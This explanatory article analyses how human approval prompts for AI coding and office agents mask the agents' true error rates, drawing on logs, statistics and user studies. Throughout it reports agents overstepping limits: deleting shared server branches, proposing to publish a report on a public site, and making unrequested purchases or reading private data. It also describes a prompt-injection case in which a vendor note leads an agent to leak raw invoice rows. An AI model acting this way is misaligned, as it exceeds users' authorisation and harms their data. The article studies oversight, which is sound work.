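# How human approval steps mask the error rates of AI agents

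## What an approval step does and what the log then records

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mailbox, and chooses its own actions to complete a task someone has given it. Anthropic's overview *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs something from the user. Because those actions can delete files, send messages or spend money, many products add an approval step, which holds a proposed action until a person allows or denies it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such a step in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026.

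Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, and others sit on a server that colleagues share. The agent finds the branches on the server whose names fit a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. The programmer, who meant only the local branches, denies the command with a short note. The agent then deletes the old local branches and the session ends as an ordinary success, so a later count of incidents will not include the agent's mistake.

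Everything in this example except the denial really happened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that received that instruction, listed the remote branches, built the pattern and issued the delete. The agent makes the same mistake in both versions, but only the real one ended up in Anthropic's internal incident log.

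The deletion counts as a harmful action, meaning a proposed action that would cause damage or go beyond what the user authorised. It would count even if nobody needed those branches any more, because the programmer never authorised work on the server. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might propose something dangerous. It may be overeager and take more initiative than the user would accept. It may misjudge an action's reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a private one. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic tests for but had not seen in practice at the time of writing. An approval step stops the action in the same way whatever the cause.

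### The path of one action

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a proposed action in Claude Code goes through several checks before any person sees it. Hooks, which are scripts that a user or employer has installed to inspect actions, run first. Deny rules, which block an action outright, come next, followed by ask rules, which force a request to the user. The session's permission mode then applies, and after it the allow rules, which let a class of actions run without a new approval request. The action goes to a person only if none of these checks has settled the matter, so the reviewer never sees an action that an earlier check approved.

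The programmer in the example works in Manual mode, where a person answers the requests. (According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, where a second model decides instead.) Claude Code lists the branches without asking, because it does not need approval for read-only commands like this, but the deletion has to wait for the programmer's answer. The programmer sees a one-line description, the command and a choice of answers, which Anthropic's page on permissions lists: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; on some prompts, yes and switch to auto mode; and no.

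For a shell command, the second answer saves an allow rule that applies in later sessions anywhere in the same repository. If the programmer's settings had already contained a rule allowing every command that begins with "git", the program that manages branches, the deletion would have run without an approval request.

If the user denies an action without a comment, the agent stops and waits. If the user attaches a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the denial and continues working. Work therefore often continues after a denial. The agent may propose a better action or another bad one, and a single misunderstanding can produce several proposed actions before the user and the agent resolve it.

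An organisation can have Claude Code export events, and Anthropic's monitoring documentation lists their fields. Every permission decision produces one event. For the denied deletion, it would contain the tool (the command line), the decision ("reject"), the source of the decision ("user_reject") and routine details such as the time. It has no field for whether the action was harmful. The log includes the text of the command only if someone has switched on detailed logging, and the wording of the user's original request only if an administrator chooses to include it. Claude Code writes a separate event recording the outcome of each action that ran, but never for a rejected action.

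With the default settings, the log records the near loss of a team's shared branches only as a user rejecting a shell command. It would record the same thing if the user had rejected a harmless test run because they preferred to start it by hand.

The source field separates a person's answers from automatic decisions, but it groups everything decided by settings, rules or the permission mode under "config", without showing which one applied. Closing the prompt without answering counts as a rejection and has its own label. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some technical failures of the prompt as user rejections, so older logs may contain rejections that no person made.

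Other products keep much the same record. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and by default asks before an action reaches outside the user's working folder or uses the network. Deleting branches on a server needs the network, so Codex too would ask in a default session. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its decision event records whether the action was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Codex exports nothing until someone turns the export on. Outside programming, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office chores such as filing expenses, logs the same accept or reject decision and the same list of sources.

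### Forms of human screening

A person can also screen an agent in ways other than approving single actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It cites earlier work that sorted oversight into control set up in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. Rules belong to the first group. The other three need a person's attention during or after the work, and they differ a good deal in what they can prevent.

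Approval of a single action is the only kind of approval that holds back each covered step until someone has looked at it, which makes it the natural defence against anything irreversible. But it gives the reviewer a narrow view. A reviewer who approves a command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains, and a series of steps can do damage even if each looks harmless alone. How well the reviewer can judge an action also depends heavily on what the prompt displays. Wang and colleagues found that most command-level prompts show the raw command, which programmers can judge but most other people can't, while some products ask little more than whether to allow the action.

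A reviewer can also approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes out what it intends to do, and the user then approves the plan or sends it back. Correcting a wrong approach takes little work at this stage. A programmer who doesn't want server branches deleted will object to a plan that says "delete old branches on the server", but won't notice the misunderstanding if the plan says "remove old branches", which is as ambiguous as the original instruction. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the later steps will follow the plan. According to Anthropic's guide, when approving the plan the user chooses whether to keep checking edits one by one or let the agent proceed in auto mode.

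When plan review prevents a harmful step, the agent never proposes the command, so even a complete log of commands does not record the averted harm.

Some approval steps come even later, when the user reviews finished work. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes two checkpoints in the coding agent Devin, one at the plan and one at the pull request, the bundle of changes that the agent offers for merging into the main code. Claude Code's accept-edits mode lets the agent change files in the project while the user reads the differences afterwards. This works well for code because version control keeps the old text and a reviewer can refuse the change before it reaches anyone else. It does nothing about effects outside the files. A list of changed lines doesn't show that branches have been deleted from a server, and the review comes too late to stop an email from going out or a password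 from leaking.

Finally, a user can interrupt an agent while it runs. This limits damage that builds up slowly, such as a long series of misguided edits, but it requires somebody to be watching and is rarely fast enough to stop an action that takes a second. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, where a turn is the work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns but approved fewer actions individually. Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

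An interruption is poor evidence that something harmful was under way. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate those from the rest.

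### Four outcomes and who counts them

In the simplest approval step, a person allows or denies a single requested action, which is either harmful or harmless. This gives four possible outcomes, and the usual sources of evidence cover some much better than others.

| Outcome | Incident count | User complaints | Full action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, allowed | One incident, if someone notices the damage and traces it to the agent | Likely, if the user notices | An acceptance and a result, with no mark of harm |
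| Harmful, denied | Nothing | Occasional, from a user whom the near miss alarmed | A rejection, with no mark of harm |
| Harmless, allowed | Nothing | Perhaps annoyance at the request | An acceptance and a result |
| Harmless, denied | Nothing | Rare | A rejection |

An incident count covers part of the first row. A full log covers all four rows, but it sorts actions by whether they were allowed or denied. Measuring how often the agent goes wrong requires sorting them into harmful and harmless.

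Denials are a poor measure of harmful actions, because people also deny actions when they have changed their minds, dislike the method or want to do the job themselves. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach, since a bare "reject" doesn't record which one the user meant. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users turn down 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but it would be strange to conclude that 39% of its plans are dangerous. Approval doesn't show that an action was safe either, because the reviewer may have missed the harm.

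To measure harm from a log of decisions, someone has to judge whether each action was harmful. This is slow because they need to know what the user asked for, what the agent proposed and what the action would have done. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer, it had 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions to measure false alarms, but only 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so they could not include a harmful action that an employee approved and nobody noticed.

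For a later analysis, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. The second grade was necessary because the same command can be a mistake in one session and what the user wanted in another.

The raw error rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. The screened error rate is the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer denies. A harmful action that runs under an allow rule adds to both error rates. It also lowers the catch rate, however careful the reviewer is, because the reviewer never sees it.

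Dividing the number of incidents by the number of proposed actions gives an estimate of the screened error rate, probably a low one because some damage goes unnoticed. Anyone thinking of letting the agent run without approval needs the raw error rate. A reader who knew the catch rate could calculate the raw rate from the screened rate, but none of the ordinary records contains the catch rate. A month without incidents is what one would expect if the agent proposed nothing harmful, or if it tried to delete the shared branches every morning and the programmer refused every time.

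## How screening changes the measured error rate

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month and 100 of them are harmful. The reviewer denies 80 of the harmful actions and allows the other 20, which cause damage. The raw error rate is 1%, the catch rate is 80%, and the screened error rate is 0.2%. An error rate calculated from incidents can't exceed 0.2%, even if someone notices all the damage.

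The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the raw error rate and c the catch rate. Of N proposed actions, pN are harmful. The reviewer denies a share c of those, so p(1 − c)N harmful actions run. Dividing by N gives:

screened error rate = p(1 − c)

Dividing the agent's true error rate, p, by the measured rate, p(1 − c), gives the correction factor 1/(1 − c), which depends only on the catch rate, c. In the hypothetical month, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the agent makes five errors for every incident counted.

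| Catch rate | Harmful actions that run, per 100 proposed | Correction factor | Raw error rate behind an (invented) screened rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 20 | 2% |

The factor grows slowly when the catch rate is low and very fast when it is high. Raising the catch rate from 10% to 20% increases the factor from 1.11 to 1.25, while going from 95% to 99% increases it from 20 to 100. A rough guess at the catch rate is therefore good enough when the reviewer catches few errors, but close to useless when the reviewer catches nearly all of them.

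The factor is smaller when allow rules let some harmful actions skip the approval request. If a reviewer denies 80% of the harmful actions they see, but half of all harmful actions skip the request, c is 40% and the factor drops from 5 to 1.67.

Some people prefer to divide the number of errors by the number of actions that ran, instead of the number proposed. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) proves a formula like this for a language model's answers, where a deployer sends a share b of the answers to review and releases the rest. The error rate among the released answers is p(1 − c)/(1 − b), where c is now the share of errors that went to review. For an approval step, the denied actions take the place of the reviewed answers. Suppose the reviewer in the invented month also denied 220 harmless actions, for a total of 300 denials. The error rate among the 9,700 actions that ran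 is then 0.206% instead of 0.2%. The choice of denominator hardly matters when people approve nearly everything, but it would matter for plans, which Claude Code users reject far more often.

If an agent's raw error rate is p and the reviewer catches a fraction c of its errors, screening lowers the measured rate by pc. The errors caught are both the harm the reviewer prevented and the harm missing from the incident count. A reviewer who approves almost everything prevents little harm and leaves the count nearly accurate, while one who catches 95% of errors prevents nearly all the harm but leaves the count too low by a factor of 20. For a given agent, the count is lowest when the reviewer catches the most errors, so it is a poor guide to whether the approval step is still needed.

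How much screening lowers the measured error rate depends on how often reviewers catch errors. When Anthropic showed paid testers a dangerous command, 13.6% of them denied it. At that rate, the agent's raw error rate would be only about 1.16 times the measured rate. If ordinary users do no better, the rate of incidents they experience is close to the raw error rate, and the approval step gives them little protection.

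Reviewers could preserve this information by marking each denial as "harmful" or "other reason", which the usual logs don't record. The 80 denials marked "harmful" could then be added to the 20 incidents.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two teams each run an agent for 10,000 actions. The first team has a good agent and an inattentive reviewer. The agent proposes 20 harmful actions and the reviewer denies 2, so 18 run. The second team has a much worse agent and a careful reviewer. The agent proposes 360 harmful actions and the reviewer denies 342, so 18 run. Both teams report 18 incidents and a screened error rate of 0.18%, although the second agent proposes harmful actions 18 times as often. If both teams removed the approval step and nothing else changed, the first would have 20 incidents in its next 10,000 actions and the second would have 360.

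These are only two of the possible pairs. Any raw error rate p from 0.18% upwards fits the record, provided the catch rate c is 1 − 0.18%/p. In statistical terms, the data do not identify p. Collecting more incidents of the same kind doesn't help. With ten million actions, we could estimate the product p(1 − c) very precisely, but p and c would be as uncertain as before.

A full log of decisions is somewhat more informative than an incident count because it also puts an upper limit on p, since the reviewer can't have denied more harmful actions than they denied in total. If both logs contain 400 denials, the number of harmful proposals is between 18 (every denied action was harmless) and 418 (every one was harmful). That puts p between 0.18% and 4.18%, a 23-fold range. Both agents' error rates fit this range if the inattentive reviewer denied 398 harmless actions and the careful one denied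 58.

Gulati and Wunder also warn that a company announcing both a higher catch rate and fewer incidents for the same agent may be reporting one improvement twice. In their formula, the catch rate and the remaining error rate determine each other once the raw error rate and the share held back are fixed.

### A month without incidents

Suppose that 10,000 proposed actions produce no harm. If the screened error rate is s, the chance of this result is (1 − s)^10,000. The largest s that still leaves a 5% chance is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Doctors use this "rule of three" for operations that have had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. With more than 30 patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/n,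 where n is the number of patients.

That limit applies to the agent and the reviewer together. To get a limit on the agent, divide by 1 − c:

| Catch rate | Upper limit on the raw error rate after 10,000 actions without harm |
|---|---|
| 0% (no reviewer) | 0.03% |
| 80% | 0.15% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| Unknown | None |

The last row follows because an unknown catch rate could be 100%, in which case even a very bad agent would have a clean record. Counting denials would again show that p is at most about the share of actions denied.

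Human review in effect reduces the sample size. If the reviewer catches 95% of harmful actions, only one in twenty can cause an incident, so 10,000 reviewed actions without an incident give as much evidence about the agent as 500 unreviewed ones. Lowering the upper limit on the agent's error rate to 0.03% would take 200,000 reviewed actions without an incident.

Unnoticed damage weakens the evidence further. *Missing data as data* compares two cities with no reported burglaries, one where 99% of residents answered and one where 10% did. The lack of reports is much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare in the first city. If a team notices only half of the harm its agent causes, the limits in the table double, to 0.3% at a catch rate of 80% and 1.2% at 95%.

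According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators tell companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and advise them not to calculate frequencies from spontaneous reports. Complaints from an agent's users are also spontaneous reports, so a similar caution applies to error rates calculated from them.

### From single actions to whole tasks

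Small error rates per action add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 actions, the raw error rate is 0.1% and the catch rate is 80%. Without screening, about 9.5% of tasks contain at least one harmful action (1 − 0.999^100). With screening, the rate per action falls to 0.02%, and about 2% of tasks contain at least one harmful action that is carried out.

A user who watches fifty such tasks would expect to see one accident with approval, and accidents in nearly five of the tasks without it.

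The ratio between 9.5% and 2% is a little under 5, and it shrinks as tasks get longer. With 1,000 actions per task, 63% of unscreened tasks and 18% of screened ones contain a harmful action, a ratio of about 3.5. The correction factor is exact for rates per action and for the total number of harmful actions, but it overstates the change in the share of tasks that go wrong, because a task with three harmful actions counts only once. Many businesses also don't let agents take 100 actions without interruption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

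All these figures assume independence, meaning that every action has the same chance of being harmful whatever came before, and the reviewer is equally likely to catch each harmful one. Real agents probably violate this assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates the effect of repeated exposure, which the calculation above describes, from other ways long tasks go wrong. An agent may keep reusing a mistaken belief, gradually drift from its goal or plan, or make one error that causes several later ones.

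Screening reduces the share of tasks with a harm by a smaller proportion when errors come in groups. If 100 harmful actions are scattered at random across 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each, they affect about 95 tasks. If they come in runs of five, because each misunderstanding produces five bad proposals, they affect only about 20. A reviewer who judges each proposal separately and catches 80% of the harmful ones will still let at least one through in two-thirds of those runs. Screening then reduces the share of tasks with a harm from about 2% to 1.3%, compared with a drop from 9.5% to 2% when errors are independent. The rates per action are the same in both cases.

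Grouped errors can have two causes, which are hard to tell apart in a log. An early mistake may make later ones more likely, or some tasks may be harder from the start. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) tries to separate the two in 163 sessions of GitHub's cloud coding agents, which contain 161 decisions with an error. It tests whether a session's past errors help to predict the next one after allowing for differences in background risk. The errors are invalid actions and false statements about the project, most of which needn't be harmful in the sense used for p, but the distinction also applies to harmful actions. If one such action makes others more likely, a well-placed denial can prevent several harms.

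### When the catch rate varies

So far c has been a single number, but reviewers find some errors much easier to see than others. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed small but impactful errors when they read a long display of the agent's steps.

Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful proposals. Fifty would delete the wrong files, and the reviewer catches 90% of these. The other fifty would give a program more access than it needs, and the reviewer catches 10% of these. The incident record will contain 5 bad deletions and 45 bad grants of access. A team reading it would reasonably conclude that the agent has a problem with access but is fairly safe with files. If the team then removed the approval step, bad deletions would rise from 5 to 50 and bad grants from 45 to 50.

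So a single correction factor for all harm, which is 2 in this example, can be far off for any one type. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, avoids this by giving each class of fault its own catch rate. It defines the rate as 1 − Pr[both miss]/p, which is the screened-rate formula solved for c. Its values are modeling assumptions, so they don't show which faults people miss. They do make clear that a reviewer helps least with faults that both the agent and the reviewer tend to overlook, which are the ones that end up dominating an incident record.

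The overall catch rate also depends on the agent. If a new version makes only 10 bad deletions but still makes 50 bad grants, harmful proposals fall by 40%. Incidents fall by only 8%, from 50 to 46, because the developer has mostly fixed errors that the reviewer was already catching. The catch rate drops from 50% to 23%, although the reviewer is as careful as before. A catch rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

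Reviewers' catch rates change as well. Suppose an agent's raw error rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, while the reviewer grows careless and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The screened rate stays at 0.2%, so the improvement doesn't show up in the incident count. If the agent had stayed the same, the fall in the catch rate would have doubled the screened rate to 0.4%, and the team might well have blamed the latest model update. A reviewer who becomes more careful can hide a decline in the agent's performance in the same way.

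*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable when fresh and becomes less reliable as requests pile up. The paper acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and all its experiments use the same 125 actions. It is therefore better evidence that such a decline could matter than of how large the decline is.

A given drop in a reviewer's catch rate increases incidents by a larger proportion when the catch rate starts high. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 83% to 95%, an increase of about a seventh. The same 12-point drop from a catch rate of 95% would more than triple the number of incidents. A sudden change in an incident record is therefore more likely to come from the reviewer if the reviewer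 used to catch nearly all harmful actions.

### The same problem in courts and clinics

Statisticians have long studied two versions of this problem. In one, nobody learns what would have happened in the cases that a decision-maker refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this version. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had the same problem when they compared an algorithm with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), because their data on new crimes covered only released defendants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) adds lending and hiring, where a bank sees repayment only on loans it made and an employer sees the work only of people it hired.

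D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. But there was no repayment data for loans that the officer refused and the system would have approved. An agent without an approval step is an extreme case of the second kind, since it would carry out every action the reviewer refused.

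Lakkaraju and colleagues compare decision-makers by their acceptance rate and their "failure rate", the number of accepted cases that turned out badly divided by the number of all cases, including refused ones. For an agent's actions, that failure rate is the screened error rate. D'Amour also explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that generalizes the range derived earlier from 400 denials. Data from human decisions can only narrow the error rate of an AI system acting alone to a range. When the data come from a single human-run system, the width of that range is proportional to the share of cases that the people refused and the AI would have accepted.

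*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person deciding may know things that the data don't contain. This makes it risky to narrow the range by assuming that denied actions are about as harmful as similar approved ones. For example, the programmer who refuses to let the agent delete branches on the server knows which branches the task was about, so an approved deletion with almost the same command is a poor guide to how harmful the denied one would have been.

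Approval steps have one advantage over bail hearings, which is that someone can often work out what a denied command would have done by reading it. Inspecting a jailed defendant can't show whether they would have turned up in court.

The second version comes from medicine, where it is called verification bias, and concerns the cases that a test lets through. Doctors usually confirm a suspicious result with a biopsy or another reliable examination, but they rarely examine people whose result was normal. They therefore see most of the illness that the test found and little of what it missed. In an approval step, a denial corresponds to an abnormal result, and the catch rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects.

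*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, and 50 have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have the disease. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had the disease, which suggests about 50 cases among all 400. The same reasoning suggests about 67 cases among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. This correction is an older method by Begg and Greenes, and it is valid only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

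The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few patients. With 2 missed cases among the 40 biopsies, it is 77%; with 1, it is 87%; with none, it is 100%. If these were catch rates, the correction factors would be 4.3, 7.7 and infinity, respectively. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a real study, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a test of self-collected samples for cervical cancer. A single missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

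Unrecognised verification bias used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

An incident count from an agent's log leaves out the harmful actions that the reviewer denied. An estimate of the reviewer's catch rate from the same log tends to leave out the harmful actions that the reviewer approved and nobody noticed. Anthropic's 52 cases of overeager behaviour leave out these unnoticed actions, so a catch rate calculated from them would probably be too high.

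Comparing two reviewers' catch rates is easier than measuring either rate. Coibion and colleagues (1994), in *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, could not calculate the sensitivity of their screening tests because women with negative results had no biopsy. They instead compared how many confirmed cases each test found among the women screened. Two reviewers who judge the same proposed actions can be compared the same way. If one denies 30 actions that prove harmful and the other denies 20, the first reviewer's catch rate is one and a half times the second's, whatever p is, but the rates could be 90% and 60%, or 9% and 6%.

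Measuring the absolute error rate requires checking approved actions that raised no suspicion, preferably a random sample of them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) includes such random checks in a scheme for auditing AI decisions, and gives more weight to errors found in decisions that were less likely to be checked.

### What the formula leaves out

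The formula p(1 − c) correctly describes any log because it follows from the definitions. It predicts what an agent would do without a reviewer only if the agent would then propose the same actions. D'Amour lists this among the assumptions behind the lending analysis, where what happens in one case must not depend on the decision in another. The assumption is plausible for loans to strangers but much less so for an agent, because an agent reacts when a reviewer rejects its actions.

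An agent may react to a rejection by trying again. Suppose it misunderstands a request and proposes the same unwanted deletion up to three times, to a reviewer who has an 80% chance of catching it each time. The deletion gets through in 49% of such cases, compared with 20% for a single attempt. The log contains an average of 2.4 harmful proposals per misunderstanding, but without a reviewer the agent would have made the deletion only once. Multiplying incidents by the correction factor of 5 gives the 2.4 figure, and so overstates the harm that the reviewer was preventing.

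The second attempt may also be a different action. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then proposed to publish it on a public code-sharing site. It would not have proposed this if the upload had worked. A denial could likewise lead an agent to propose something worse than its first attempt.

User corrections have the opposite effect. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up ten repositories, and the agent misreads the instruction so that it would make a harmful deletion in each. The programmer denies the first deletion and types "local branches only", and the agent handles the other nine repositories correctly. The log contains one harmful proposal, but without the approval step there would have been ten harmful deletions. The correction factor can't recover the other nine because the agent never proposed them. Whether retries or corrections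 have the larger effect probably depends on how often people explain their denials.

The raw error rate also depends on which tasks users give the agent. Someone who expects to approve each step may give an agent access to a live database that they would never let it touch unsupervised. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for their most delicate work, p was higher in those sessions before any review, so the two percentages don't isolate the effect of the reviewer.

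## Experiments that put harmful actions before human reviewers

Logs don't contain the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that reviewers deny. Experimenters can measure it by planting harmful actions, because they then know about the ones that reviewers approve without noticing. In three studies from the second half of 2026, people approved or denied an agent's proposed actions and caught from 13.6% to 75.8% of the harmful ones. In a fourth study, programmers reviewed code that an agent had already written.

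### A rare dangerous command

Anthropic ran the largest of these studies while deciding whether Claude Code should keep asking people for approval by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers (called "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's results chart) for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

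Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) denied the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The company's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but 6 of those that testers had denied.

The testers had little reason to protect the environment, since it held none of their own work. A developer who would stop a command that wipes a company database might allow the same command on a machine that someone else will delete that evening. Knowing about the evaluation may instead have made testers more likely to deny the command. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers denied ordinary requests. If they denied 5% of everything, for instance, about 53 of the 143 denials would have happened regardless of the command, and only about 9% of testers would have reacted to the danger itself.

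Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because a low human catch rate supported the default it later chose. Its article describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was.

The drop in the denial rate over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with other testers who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say that the command's position in the session was random. Even if it was, testers had to get through 50 requests to end up in the late group, and people who approve without reading get through requests faster. The late group may therefore have contained more careless testers from the start. The article doesn't give the group sizes either. If the late group had 100 testers, 5 denials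 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but the experiment can't show how much.

People can recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. But the players had chosen a game about catching threats, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats.

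Some of the players' success came from denying many commands. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Programmers routinely run a command that clears out a folder of build files, yet players blocked it 45% of the time. Anyone can catch every threat by refusing everything, so a catch rate means little without the share of harmless requests that were blocked.

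### Errands nobody asked for

Some actions, unlike erasing a disk, are harmful only because the user didn't ask for them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such actions on 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of preparing for a trip. Of its 18 proposed actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

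One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they could clearly tell the two kinds apart. Of the unrequested actions, they denied a public post about the trip 79% of the time, but a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight only 12% of the time. They denied each of the other five, which involved small purchases, private data and the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, between 65% and 68% of the time.

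It is debatable whether approving the phone call was a mistake. Yan counts each approval as a failure to block overreach because the call went beyond the assigned task. But a user who reads a clear description of an unrequested action and says yes has arguably authorised it. Excluding the phone call raises the catch rate from 59.6% to about 68%. The lower figure is the right one for judging how often the agent exceeds its instructions, while the higher one comes closer to measuring how well people stop actions they would object to.

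A second group of 44 people reviewed only the actions that a model had not approved in advance. The model approved eight of the necessary actions and left ten actions for the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Compared with the first group, requests fell from 18 to 10, and the share that were unrequested rose from 39% to 70%. Participants spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the first group. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fewer requests make people more careful, because the session took about 11 minutes and even 18 requests are unlikely to have tired anyone.

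The remaining 35 people began by setting a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could allow the whole category, forbid it, or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. Adjusted for the mix and order of actions, that rate was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran by hand, so the allow rules accounted for few of them.

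It isn't clear why people who had just set rules approved more. The strictest participants forbade some categories outright and never saw those requests, so the people who did see them were more lenient, but that can't be the whole explanation. Of the 31 people in this group who received the request to buy a lounge pass, 19 approved it. Even if the four who didn't receive it had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to review every action. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that anything still reaching them is fairly safe, but Yan didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

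Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. The result was much the same among the original participants. A bigger limitation is that the participants, who received $10 each, were spending imaginary money and guarding imaginary messages.

### What the prompt shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was that an approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so reviewers lacked information they needed to judge it.

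*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the prompt matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and a reviewer who sees only this request cannot tell that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

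The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in a sentence above the buttons. In the invoice case, that sentence stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but not that this broke the user's instructions.

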